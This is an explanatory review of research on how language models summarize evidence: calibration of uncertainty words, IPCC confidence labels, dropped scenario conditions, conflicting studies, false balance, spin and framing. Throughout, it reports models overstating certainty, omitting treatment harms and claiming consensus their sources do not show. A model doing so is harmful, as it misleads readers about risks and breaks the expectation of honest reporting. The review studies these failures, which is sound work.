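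No model scored above 0.40 on uncertainty, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. The models mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", however spread out the numbers were. Giving them the exact central value and a measure of concentration did not help, which suggests they had trouble choosing the words, not just reading the list.

However, the uncertainty test may be too harsh, because the artificial predictions were all fairly precise. For a central value of 55%, the widest had a 95% range of about 41% to 68% and the narrowest about 52% to 58%, so a moderate phrase is defensible for many of them. GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57 when the researchers scored the answers against the actual spread of the probabilities. The models also had to choose a word from a list, while a summary can print the range, so the results are most relevant when a user asks for plain language without numbers.

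### Confidence labels in climate reports

The IPCC attaches two kinds of label to its findings. *Likelihood* terms such as "unlikely" stand for ranges of probability. *Confidence* terms, from "very low" to "very high", describe how good the evidence is and how much experts agree. A summary that changes "low confidence" to "unlikely" therefore reports that a finding is probably false, when the IPCC meant only that the evidence for it is weak or disputed.

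For *CLIMATEX*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) collected 8,094 sentences with confidence labels from the IPCC's latest assessment. They removed the labels from 300 of them and had three models predict whether each label was low, medium, high or very high. GPT-4 did best, with 47.0% correct when given four examples. Three people without climate expertise averaged 36.3%, and random guessing would give 25%.

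All three models overestimated confidence for sentences labelled low or medium. This is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it seems, because if the labels count as 0, 1, 2 and 3, random guesses average 1.5, which is above the correct value for both. The average error over all sentences is more informative. It was close to zero for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but about +0.7 for Cohere's Command-XL, which was overconfident overall.

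The follow-up, *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025), found only a small improvement. Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed 48.7% of labels correctly, while a much smaller model trained on the dataset reached 53.7%. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for longer eventually made it less accurate and more overconfident. With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 89.3%, but IPCC reports are public, so it may often have found the original sentence with its label.

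In these tests, a model has to work out a missing label from what it knows about climate science, whereas a model summarizing an IPCC report already has the label in the text. A model could therefore guess every label correctly and still cut "(medium confidence)" from a summary to save space, or guess at random and still copy it every time. The ClimateX results are more relevant to people who ask a chatbot about climate change without giving it a source.

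### When the scenario goes missing

Climate projections also depend on future emissions, so researchers calculate them under several scenarios. As *Quantifying Decarbonization Speed Across Climate Scenarios* (2026) explains, these scenarios usually come without likelihoods. A summary that drops the scenario therefore makes a conditional projection look like a forecast of what will happen.

Combining scenarios into one range can also mislead. Suppose an assessment projects 1 to 2 degrees of warming with low emissions and 3 to 5 degrees with high emissions. A summary that gives "1 to 5 degrees" includes 2.5 degrees, which is in neither range. It also hides that warming depends on choices about emissions, and makes the gap between the scenarios look like scientific uncertainty.

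In the job study, an overall forecast would need the probability p that firms adopt the technology quickly:

overall effect = p × effect if fast + (1 − p) × effect if slow

Reporting a "net loss of 2%" without the condition treats fast adoption as certain. The net effect is −2.0% under fast adoption, but the economists don't give the probability of fast adoption, p. If, purely for illustration, the effect under slow adoption is zero, the overall effect is −1.8% when p is 0.9 and −0.2% when p is 0.1.

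No study seems to report how often model summaries drop the scenario behind an estimate. The closest evidence is from Hwang and colleagues, who checked whether abstracts of trials reported who could take part. That information is comparable to a scenario condition because a trial's result applies most directly to people like its participants. GPT-3.5 reported it adequately in 55% of its abstracts, compared with 76% of the original abstracts. GPT-3.5 was a 2023 model, and details of a trial's participants are easier to find than an assumption stated several pages before the estimate.

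Researchers already have some of the tools for a better test. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists ten error types for financial summaries, with separate codes for wrong numbers and omitted qualifiers. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) gives an LLM judge six questions about certainty. One is whether the summary presents a conditional claim as definite, and another is whether it preserves the size and wording of probabilities. None of the six covers missing intervals, so a test based on them would need at least one more question.

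## Summaries of studies that disagree

Studies of the same question often have different results. Summarizing them well requires identifying the disagreement, determining whether it is real, and judging how much weight to give each study. This is harder than copying an interval from one paper, because the combined result may not appear in any source.

### Counting studies and weighing them

Suppose two more invented studies estimate job losses under fast adoption. One finds losses of 5% (95% interval 1% to 9%), and the other finds losses of 3% (−1% to 7%, where −1% means a gain of 1%). Only the first interval excludes zero, so one summarizer could write, "Half the studies found job losses," while another might write, "It is uncertain whether the technology causes job losses."

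The first sentence is a count of results, while the second is a judgement about the evidence as a whole, and here that judgement is too cautious. The two estimates are close and equally precise, so if their errors are independent, the combined estimate is 4% and the half-width of its interval shrinks to 4 ÷ √2 ≈ 2.8 percentage points. The interval then runs from about 1.2% to 6.8%, so the two studies together are better evidence of job losses than either is alone.

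The summary "Half the studies found job losses" would also be true if one study found a loss of 5% (4 to 6) and the other a gain of 5% (4 to 6). Those results do conflict. Averaging them would give zero with a narrow interval, which neither study supports. A good summary would report both results and look for a reason for the difference, such as the countries studied.

Studies can also agree that something works but disagree about how well. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example from a Cochrane review of cholera vaccines. Vaccinated people had 0.24 times the usual risk of cholera over two years in one trial (95% interval 0.19 to 0.30) and 0.55 times the usual risk in the other (0.41 to 0.74). The review's combined figure is 0.36, and its interval (0.16 to 0.81) is wider than either trial's.

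The interval is so wide because the reviewers allowed the vaccine's true effect to vary between settings. They gave each trial the weight

weight = 1 ÷ (SE² + τ²)

where SE is the trial's standard error and τ² measures how much the true effect varies. On the logarithmic scale used for such ratios, SE² is about 0.01 for one trial and 0.02 for the other, while τ² is 0.33, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the disagreement. If the reviewers had assumed a single true effect (τ² = 0), the same data would have given about 0.32, with an interval of only 0.27 to 0.38. A summary that says the vaccine "cuts cholera by 64%" hides the disagreement, and one that says the trials "disagree about whether it works" invents a worse one.

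### Matching the conclusions of medical reviews

Polzak and colleagues built a benchmark called MedEvidence to test whether models reach the same conclusions as Cochrane reviewers when given the same studies. Each of its 284 questions, drawn from 100 reviews, asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. A model can also answer "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data".

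The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviews on 62.4% of questions (95% interval 56.4% to 68.5%), and GPT-4.1 on 60.4%. There were 53 questions that every model got wrong. Models did best when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect", which they rarely chose. They often answered "no difference" instead, which could falsely reassure a reader.

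One such question was about Covid-19 infections in schools that replaced ten days of isolation with daily testing. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", based on a single trial. The Cochrane review described the effect as uncertain because the interval was wide and many test results for staff were missing. The model also used the figure for symptomatic infections, but the question covered all infections.

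Models could also overstate uncertainty. Another question was whether drainage affects the formation of lymphocysts (pockets of lymph fluid). DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect" because one trial had mixed results and a second found no significant difference. The correct answer was "no difference", because the Cochrane review had pooled the trials and found no significant difference overall.

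DeepSeek V3's answer is still defensible, since failing to detect a difference does not rule one out.

Annotators also gave "X reduces Y" and "X may reduce Y" the same label, so a model could drop every hedge and still get full marks. The reference answers are the reviews' own conclusions, and a second team of experts might have differed on some of them too.

Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack skepticism towards weak studies. They report that DeepSeek V3 answered 92.5% of questions correctly when every study supported the review's answer, and 41.2% when none did. This evidence is partly circular, because DeepSeek V3 itself had judged which answer each study supported. For a question with one study, full agreement mostly means that the model had already answered correctly. The reviewers' own ratings of certainty are better evidence, since models matched fewer of the reviews' conclusions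 as the rated certainty fell.

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested skepticism more directly. They took 203 MedEvidence questions with clear answers and, in both the questions and the trials, replaced the treatment with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a poison. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly accepted the altered trials. Given an HIV trial with a "ladder" group, one model planned to subtract the control group's percentage from the ladder group's. Even when the prompt encouraged skepticism, no model's rate of "uncertain" answers was more than 13 percentage points higher for the altered treatments than for the real ones.

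These answers are faithful, and the trials' methods and numbers stayed the same. The test therefore shows that models follow the text they are given, but it shows less about how they handle a small or badly run trial.

### Scoring whether a text admits a conflict

Most faithfulness metrics treat all the sources as one document, so a claim passes if any source supports it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, propose a metric that checks each source separately. A language model splits a text into small claims and labels every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. Two scores follow:

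count score = claims with both supporting and contradicting documents ÷ all claims

ratio score = average over claims of [contradicting documents ÷ (supporting + contradicting documents)]

Lower count and ratio scores are better. Suppose nine studies find job losses and one finds gains. The claim "Technology costs jobs" gets a count score of 1 and a ratio score of 0.1. The claim "Most studies find job losses, but one finds gains" should get 0 on both, because a document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it.

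The method correctly identified whether a claim had conflicting sources in 93.5% of 2,293 test cases when Gemini 3.5 Flash did the labelling. The researchers then had three models write three-paragraph reports from 100 sets of conflicting web pages.

| Model | Count score | Ratio score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.54 | 0.17 |

About half the claims in these reports were contradicted by at least one source. The ratio scores are much lower, which suggests that the models' claims usually matched the majority of sources. For GPT-5.4 Mini, dividing the ratio score (0.146) by the share of claims that were contested (0.513) implies that at most about 28% of the relevant documents contradicted a typical contested claim. The models' scores are too close to rank them with confidence, and prompts that asked for balance barely changed the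 scores.

The sources were web pages on questions such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, so the results may not apply to research papers. The scoring can also be unfair to a careful report. Liu and colleagues suspect that it counts "A reports losses; B reports gains" as two contested claims, although a reader would see both sides.

A more serious problem is that the metric treats all sources as equally reliable and does not measure whether a summary describes the balance of evidence correctly. If nine studies agreed and one disagreed, the summary "Studies are divided on whether technology costs jobs" would probably also score 0.

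### When balance is the mistake

That sentence is an example of *false balance*, in which a summary presents two sides as evenly matched when the evidence favours one. This form of over-hedging can mislead as badly as collapse. A reader told only that "studies are divided" may ignore a well-supported risk.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, tested eight models on 3,602 questions, each with two to four research abstracts. They sorted the evidence into four states:

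- *Compatible*: the findings agree or complement each other.
- *Apparent conflict*: the findings seem opposed, but the study conditions explain why. For example, a form of cholesterol had different effects on a protein in artery cells and in immune cells.
- *Substantive conflict*: the findings are opposed, and the abstracts do not explain why.
- *Insufficient evidence*: the abstracts do not answer the question. For example, they cover how a hormone affects sodium when the question is how sodium affects the hormone.

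For substantive conflicts, a model had to choose the better-supported conclusion and mention the opposing findings as limitations. The researchers told each model this rule and the evidence state, and the table shows how often its main conclusion then matched the reference answer.

| Model | Compatible | Apparent conflict | Substantive conflict | Insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 85% | 82% | 12% | 96% |
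| Qwen3.6 35B | 89% | 77% | 4% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84% | 72% | 7% | 58% |
| MedGemma 27B | 86% | 81% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 92% | 92% | 10% | 100% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 95% | 93% | 13% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 96% | 93% | 19% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 92% | 93% | 34% | 100% |

The stronger models generally scored 85% to 95% or higher when the evidence was consistent, but no model scored above 34% on substantive conflicts. An automatic analysis of 5,376 failed answers attributed 69% to the lack of a preferred conclusion and only 1.5% to misunderstanding the evidence.

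One question was about a gene variant and the risk of colorectal cancer. Qwen3.6 listed the opposing studies without drawing a conclusion. Gemini 3.6 Flash concluded that the variant was associated with lower risk, because one of the abstracts was a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. Gemini's answer is more useful, as long as it also mentions the studies that disagree.

But some of the reference conclusions are debatable, so the low scores do not mean that two-thirds or more of the answers were falsely balanced. For example, one reference answer is that a heart hormone inhibits the release of renin, a kidney enzyme, though two of the cited rat studies reported stimulation and one reported inhibition. An algorithm proposed the reference answers, and two reviewers checked them. Their 88% agreement on whether to accept an answer does not show that they would have chosen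 the same answer independently.

Stronger models also failed in a different way. In 42% of Gemini's failures and 29% of GPT-6.1 Terra's, the model committed to a conclusion that one of the sources supported, but it wasn't the reference conclusion. Some of these failures may be reasonable disagreements with the reviewers.

The test conditions may have lowered the scores too. The researchers turned off extended reasoning for GPT-6.1 Terra and the Qwen models and set it to minimal for Gemini, although reasoning might help with weighing studies. The scores also depended on the judge. On a sample of 144 answers about substantive conflicts, the main judge passed 15% and a second judge passed 24%.

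When the researchers pushed models to commit by supplying the evidence state and the rule, the share of answers that took the required action rose from 6.3% to 17.1%, but answers were less well grounded in the sources and more often self-contradictory. A model that has to pick a side may fabricate a reason for its choice.

When the models had to classify the evidence themselves in a separate task, they tended to understate conflict. On average, they classed 30% of apparent conflicts as compatible and 35% of substantive conflicts as apparent. So a model can miss a disagreement in one summary and exaggerate the importance of a disagreement in another.

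### Literature reviews and peer reviews

A model summarizing many sources also has to judge which ones are relevant to the question. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* with 102 articles that mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. Experts had already reviewed these articles and found that only 18 discussed the plume in any depth.

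Codex (running GPT-5.6 Sol), Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) and NotebookLM (Gemini 3.5) each received all 102 articles. All three recognized the 18 important articles, but Codex also classed 79% of the passing mentions as substantial, NotebookLM 77% and Claude Code 40%. A tool that makes this mistake can count an article that merely repeats a claim as independent evidence for it.

Each tool then wrote a synthesis, and two experts rated it without knowing which tool had written it. They found the texts largely accurate, with average veracity scores from 3.6 to 4.3 out of 5. The section on areas of agreement was a weak point. The tools were instructed not to claim consensus unless the sources demonstrated it, yet NotebookLM claimed "absolute consensus", and one expert noted unusually confident language from all three tools.

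One synthesis described the plume as warm and moist, as do several of its source articles, but the plume was originally defined as warm, dry air above a moist layer. A summary can therefore agree with most of its sources and still repeat a common error.

The test covered one topic, with one synthesis per tool, and the experts disagreed about quality. One gave Claude an average of 4.3 and Codex 3.3, while the other rated all three tools between 2.8 and 2.9. The prompt also named disagreement and uncertainty as a theme, so the tools did not have to identify the divide in the literature unprompted.

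Outside such a test, a tool also has to find the studies, and it cannot report a disagreement if the dissenting papers are behind a paywall. In Al Kalbani and colleagues' search test, the best of five tools found 42 of the 102 articles. Access to a university library raised Claude Code's total from 15 to 79.

Peer reviews can also conflict. Several reviewers assess a submitted paper, and an editor may summarize their opinions in a *meta-review*. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) found both positive and negative opinions about a paper's contribution to its field in 65% of cases, about its novelty in 54% and about its soundness in 42%.

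One system for writing meta-reviews has a language model rate how specific and well justified each opinion is. If reviewers disagree, the system gives less weight to opinions that score below a threshold, from 0.5 for the weakest to nearly 1 for those just below the threshold. It then multiplies each opinion's weight by a score for the quality of the whole review, and a second model writes the meta-review from the weighted opinions.

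Two people rated meta-reviews of 104 papers on a five-point scale. A new system scored 4.56 for recognizing disagreement and 4.21 for resolving it, compared with 3.64 and 3.08 for the best earlier system. This suggests that a system can acknowledge a conflict and still weigh the two sides, rather than giving them false balance.

However, the weights depend on how well a reviewer argues, not on whether the reviewer is right. A reviewer who describes a fatal error in one short sentence could get less weight than one who praises the paper at length. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underemphasize minority views. The same risk would apply to research summaries if a model judged studies by how persuasively their authors wrote.

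### Benefits and harms of the same treatment

A single trial can also have mixed findings, because a treatment may both help and harm patients. There seems to be no published figure for how often current models leave out harms when they summarize a trial, but the older evidence is worrying.

In the test by Hwang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 rarely reported harms adequately, but it stated the trial's objective more often than the original abstracts did (90% against 69%) and named the main outcome nearly as often (85% against 97%). GPT-3.5 seems to have dropped harms in particular, rather than shortening everything equally. Abiola and colleagues obtained much higher scores for harms with GPT-4o, which suggests that a newer model and detailed instructions can prevent this omission.

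The expert comments collected by Rubinstein and colleagues also describe missing safety information for several cancer treatments and from several models, not only Claude. A model can make a treatment sound safer than it is. LLaMA's output described one drug combination as having "similar efficacy but improved tolerability" compared with another, although the trial had not shown that patients tolerated it better. Since these models worked from memory, poor recall may explain some of the errors.

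*LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) offers some support for that explanation. Across 574 drugs, Wikipedia articles and research abstracts named 29% of the conditions that the drugs treat, but only 16% of the conditions that make them dangerous to take. As Qwen2.5 models grew from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, their accuracy rose by 18.3 percentage points on questions about uses but only 5.0 on questions about dangers. When a passage stated the answer, the models used both kinds of fact equally well. This is mildly reassuring for summaries, because the model has the source in front of it, but answering a question about a danger is easier than mentioning it unprompted.

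Sometimes the source itself leaves out harms. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, cites a review of 133 trial reports in leading medical journals from 2006 and 2007. Of these reports, 89% mentioned adverse events, but 27% gave no information on severe ones and 48% did not report how many patients withdrew because of adverse events. Even a faithful summary of such a report would give readers too little information about harms.

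*EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) includes a draft scoring guide that covers benefits, harms and certainty together. In one item, low-certainty evidence suggests that counselling and nicotine replacement help more smokers quit. The model must also state the certainty of the evidence and the main harms. An answer earns two points for giving the right level of certainty and one for a hedge such as "may", and loses three for presenting the benefit as proven. The guide leniently gives both points for certainty to an answer that calls the low-certainty evidence "moderate".

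## Which way summaries lean, and possible causes

A summary can be too reassuring if it leaves out a treatment's harms, or too alarming if it gives only the worst bound of a forecast. If one of these errors were much more common, readers could correct for it. But most of the evidence comes from news and product reviews, and it doesn't show a strong lean either way.

### More certain does not mean more alarming

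In the rewriting experiments, most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. That alone says nothing about alarm, because a more certain sentence can move readers in either direction:

| Source | More certain version | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Fast adoption may cost jobs" | "Fast adoption costs jobs" | Alarm |
| "Fast adoption may create jobs" | "Fast adoption creates jobs" | Reassurance |
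| "We could not detect an effect" | "There is no effect" | Reassurance |

A summary can also become more alarming without becoming more certain, for example if it keeps "could" but reports only the worst end of the range. Tone can change even when the conclusion stays the same. ChatGPT's plain language versions of Cochrane reviews sounded more confident than the human-written ones, but their conclusions fell into the same categories as those in the abstracts.

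### Changes in tone

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four small or older models summarize 1,000 broadcast news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o-mini labeled every source and every summary as positive, negative or neutral. For reviews, the label changed in 14.5% to 16.0% of summaries by three of the models and in 34.5% of those by Phi-3 Mini. For interviews, it changed in 21.9% to 26.2%. Adding up the published transitions gives the direction of the changes:

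| Model | Interviews, more positive | Interviews, more negative | Reviews, more positive | Reviews, more negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.2% | 10.6% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.0% | 10.1% | 7.6% | 7.3% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 16.4% | 9.8% | 10.7% | 23.8% |

When summarizing interviews, every model shifted the tone toward positive more often than toward negative, although the gap for the two Llama models could easily be due to chance. With reviews, three models shifted the tone in each direction about equally often, while Phi-3 Mini mostly turned positive reviews into neutral ones. For every model, at least half of the changes ended in a neutral summary, so the most common effect was to flatten the tone. But 7.3% to 8.6% of interviews went from neutral to negative.

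Some of these changes may reflect how the texts were labeled more than how they differ. In one example, a buyer praises a tablet, lists its faults and then returns it, disappointed. GPT-4o-mini labeled the review neutral and labeled GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary of it negative, but a reader could reasonably call both negative.

A larger and more recent test also found that summaries tone down anger and negativity in the news. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 American news articles from the summarizers built into three web browsers. Of the articles that expressed anger, 56.1% got a less angry summary, while 2.3% of the others got a summary that added anger. For negativity overall, the figures were 34.8% and 8.8%.

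Fear is the closest of their measures to alarm, and it changed the least. Summaries toned it down for 21.2% of fearful articles and added it to 11.7% of articles without any. These percentages have different bases, so the second can't simply be subtracted from the first. If f is the share of articles that express fear, additions and reductions balance when

0.212 × f = 0.117 × (1 − f), which gives f ≈ 36%

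With fewer fearful articles than that, summaries would have added fear more often than they reduced it. Fear fell overall in this sample, according to the researchers' paired tests, but the same summarizers could increase it overall in a calmer set of articles. Microsoft Edge reduced fear in 27% of fearful articles and added it to 6% of the rest, while Chrome reduced it in 20% and added it to 15%.

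Models may also make personal accounts sound too cheerful. In *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), model summaries of life-story interviews tended to frame events more positively than the speakers had experienced them, and gave too little emphasis to emotionally heavy events.

None of these sources is a research paper, and a summary can be calm without being balanced. Dropping a calmly worded finding such as "The drug was associated with a small rise in strokes" would make a summary calmer still, but less balanced. For medical research, the older evidence on missing harms suggests that summaries lean towards reassurance, but there is no comparable evidence for economic or climate forecasts.

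### Framing in news summaries

Measuring tone can miss a change in emphasis. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) counted a summary as *framed* if it presented the article through an identifiable interpretation, for example by assigning blame or by choosing what to leave out. In one case, the human summary reported a study's finding that burgers and sausages sold in South Africa contained meat from donkeys, goats and water buffalo. A model wrote instead of a "growing scandal" over meat products, which is more alarming and omits that the claim comes from a study.

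They analysed 15,499 summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems. Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed, and experts labeled 320 of the summaries as a check. The experts agreed with 77.8% of the "framed" verdicts, and they found framing in 16.3% of the summaries that the models had passed. The published rates correct for both kinds of error:

framing rate = 0.778 × share voted framed + 0.163 × share voted not framed

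So the lowest possible rate is 16.3%, even for a system whose summaries all pass. For health and science, the rate for human-written summaries was 31%, meaning the models' votes had classed about 24% of them as framed. Many of the larger systems exceeded 31%. Even so, human writers framed health and science the least and politics the most, at about 53%.

The labels don't record the direction of framing, so these results don't show that models sensationalize science, though they are sometimes read that way. A summary that played down a risk would count as framed, just like the one about the meat scandal. The comparison with people is also less certain than it looks, because the correction is based only on model-written summaries and may not suit human ones. The systems are old, with GPT-4 among the most capable.

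### Overstatement already in the source

A model may overstate a finding because its source does. *Spin* is reporting that makes an experimental treatment look better than the data support, such as by stressing a favourable secondary result when the main one showed no clear benefit. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) cites audits that found spin in 47% to 71% of abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the medical field. Spin exaggerates benefits and plays down harms, so a summary that repeats it will usually be too reassuring.

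In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how strongly spin affects models. They used 30 abstracts of cancer trials with no significant difference in the main outcome, and versions that other researchers had rewritten to remove the spin. In one pair, "at least as effective as comparator B" became "not more effective than comparator B". Twenty-two models rated how likely each treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10. Spin raised their ratings by an average of 3.38 points, compared with 0.71 points for clinicians and cancer researchers in an earlier experiment with the same abstracts.

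When asked directly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly identified whether an abstract contained spin 97% of the time. The models that were best at this still responded to spin more strongly than the experts did, so failure to notice spin doesn't explain their response.

However, the two versions of an abstract differ in more than wording. In one pair, the spun version reports that adding a test raised detection from 11.4% to 14.4% in women with mildly abnormal results (p = 0.035), while the version without spin gives the overall figures, 19.9% and 21.8% (p = 0.143). GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit at 7 for the spun version and 3 for the other, and part of that gap is a sensible response to different numbers. The experts saw the same differences and their ratings changed much less, so the models do seem easier to sway, but wording alone may account for less than 3.38 points.

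All 22 models then rewrote the abstracts in plain language, and three of them rated the results. Summaries of spun abstracts scored 2.47 to 4.32 points higher for benefit than summaries of unspun ones, depending on the rater. The gaps were similar when the same three models rated the abstracts themselves, so the models passed the spin on. Yun and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the models also amplified it. No patients or other lay readers rated the summaries.

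The effect was smaller in a second set of 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. Spin raised the benefit ratings by 1.99 points for abstracts and by 0.80 to 1.70 points for plain language summaries. GPT-4o wrote the versions without spin, and it may have removed less spin than the human editors did.

Even an honest abstract can sound firmer than the discussion in the same paper. Thelwall found this in six of the eight journals tested. It matters most when an article is behind a paywall and the system can read only the abstract. A system with the full text could still pick up an overconfident claim if it relied on the conclusions, because the strongest version of the main claim was sometimes there and sometimes in the abstract. However, Thelwall did not test any summaries, and all eight journals belong to one publisher.

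Models may also overstate findings because they misread the source. *Generics in science communication* found that two leading models interpreted general statements such as "the drug reduces pain" more broadly than scientists may intend. A model that takes this sentence to cover nearly all patients could then state that explicitly in its summary.

Spin can explain why a summary is misleading, but not why it goes further than its source. The changes that Peters and Chin-Yee, and Belem and colleagues, found must therefore have some other cause.

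### Shortening

A writer who needs to shorten a sentence may cut the hedges first. For example, removing "may" turns "The drug may reduce pain" into a firm claim, "The drug reduces pain."

Belem and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. In a regression, shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain than their sources, consistent with the explanation. But rewriting a finding as news still raised the chance of added certainty after they accounted for length, similarity of meaning and differences between models. They then looked only at rewrites within one word of the source's length. For several models, roughly 45% to 55% of these news rewrites still sounded more certain.

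So shortening is part of the cause, at least for single sentences, but not all of it. The second test doesn't fully rule out competition for space, since a rewrite can stay the same length by replacing a hedge with "Scientists have discovered that". Space is also much tighter in ordinary summarization. The academic abstracts in their longer-text experiments averaged 246 words, and a one-sentence summary has to drop most of that. They did not repeat the length controls for those summaries.

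Framing seems to work differently, since framed texts in *Frame In, Frame Out* were longer on average than unframed ones, although the correlation between framing and length was weak (0.19). Extra length can leave room for interpretation as well as caveats.

Whether a model cuts a passage may depend partly on where the passage appears in the source. Alessa and colleagues divided each source into thirds and found that summaries were, on average, slightly more similar to the first third than to the middle or the end. Only 4.0% to 7.6% of summaries were clearly more similar to the first third than to the middle. Even a slight tendency like this could lead models to omit caveats that come late in a research paper.

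### The model's prior beliefs

A model might also strengthen claims that fit what it learned in training and weaken those that don't. If its training data contained many articles about the benefits of a supplement, the model might change "may reduce blood pressure" to "reduces blood pressure".

Belem and colleagues looked for this pattern in scientific findings. They asked models whether they supported or opposed each claim and how certain they were, then combined the answers into one score and compared it with the direction and size of the change in certainty. The correlation was about −0.1, where 0 means no association. If prior belief explained the changes, the correlation should be positive, so prior belief doesn't seem to account for the general pattern.

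It could still matter for some claims. A correlation across hundreds of miscellaneous findings might hide an effect on a few famous or disputed ones, and a model's answer to a direct question may be a poor guide to what influences its writing. Models may also use familiar phrasing whether or not they endorse the claim. Their training data probably includes many sentences about what walnuts do to tumours, but none about a particular patient's lungs. This would fit the lower distortion in radiology, although the radiology prompts also differed.

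### Habits learned from science news

Language models learn from a lot of journalism and may copy its habits when they write about science. The two models that changed the certainty of claims most often in news rewrites, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, often used phrases typical of science reporting, such as "Researchers have discovered". The smallest GPT model, which changed certainty much less often, mostly kept the original "We find" or "Our results show". These observations come from reading the outputs and don't establish that the phrases came from news articles in the training data.

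Other evidence makes a simple version of this explanation unlikely. The judge found certainty changes in far fewer human-written news sentences than model-written ones, so the models did more than reproduce an average journalist's writing. They also changed certainty when they paraphrased scientific findings with no mention of news.

Science news isn't consistently overconfident either. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) found that cautious framing was pervasive, with words such as "may", "preliminary" and "limitations". It also found hype such as "game-changing". Of the negative articles, 67.7% discussed risks and 66.1% discussed benefits to society, so at least a third covered both. A model trained on such articles could learn to hedge and give both sides as easily as it could learn to exaggerate.

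One result even suggests that training on journalism can help. Systems further trained on BBC articles and their summaries had framing rates about 8 to 19 percentage points lower than the versions without that training. Pastorino and Moosavi warn that low framing in small systems can reflect poor writing, and BBC summaries are probably more restrained than most news. Still, the kind of journalism seems to matter. No one appears to have tested this properly by training one copy of a model on cautious science news and another on sensational science news, then comparing their summaries.

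### Training on human preferences

After pretraining, language models can be trained on the answers people prefer, which is called *preference optimization*. Developers often first train a *reward model*, which learns from people's choices to score new answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score higher. If people tend to choose confident answers, the language model may learn to sound confident.

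In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested a public reward model on answers to questions about capital cities. It scored plain statements such as "It's Nouakchott" highest, at 4.03 on average. Answers with an expression of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", averaged 0.82, and hedged answers averaged −1.86.

The human choices behind it leaned the same way, but only slightly. Across four sets of preference data, expressions of uncertainty appeared in 4.47% of the texts people chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. People did not favor emphatic answers either, since expressions of certainty were also a little more common in the rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%).

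More recent reward models have the same problem. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the one above and a leader on a public ranking. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". Hedging the correct answer reduced their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* likewise found that reward models gave higher scores to answers with high stated confidence, whatever their quality.

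Training on preferences can also add hedges. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers trained LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, on pairs ranked by an LLM judge. Across three tests, its use of "appears to be" and similar phrases rose from 798 to 1,681, and "seems to be" rose from 100 to 407, probably because the judge favoured cautious descriptions. The effect depends on which answers the human or model raters prefer, so a developer could in principle choose raters who reward faithful hedges.

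The best way to isolate the effect of a training stage is to compare versions of one model from before and after it. Zhou and colleagues did this with models from the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families. The models expressed uncertainty more often than certainty before preference training, and did the reverse afterwards. One of the models that still favored uncertainty was a GPT-3 model that had already learned to follow instructions from example answers, which suggests that preference training caused the change.

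*The Alignment Paradox* (2026), a newer comparison, puts part of the change before any preference training. It follows a family of open models through training and counts wrong answers given with high confidence. These rose from 63 to 258 when developers trained the base model on example answers, and confidence continued to rise through the later stages. But the paper measures confidence as the probability that the model assigned to answers of about three tokens. A model can assign a high probability to the word "may", so these results don't show whether the models' writing became less hedged.

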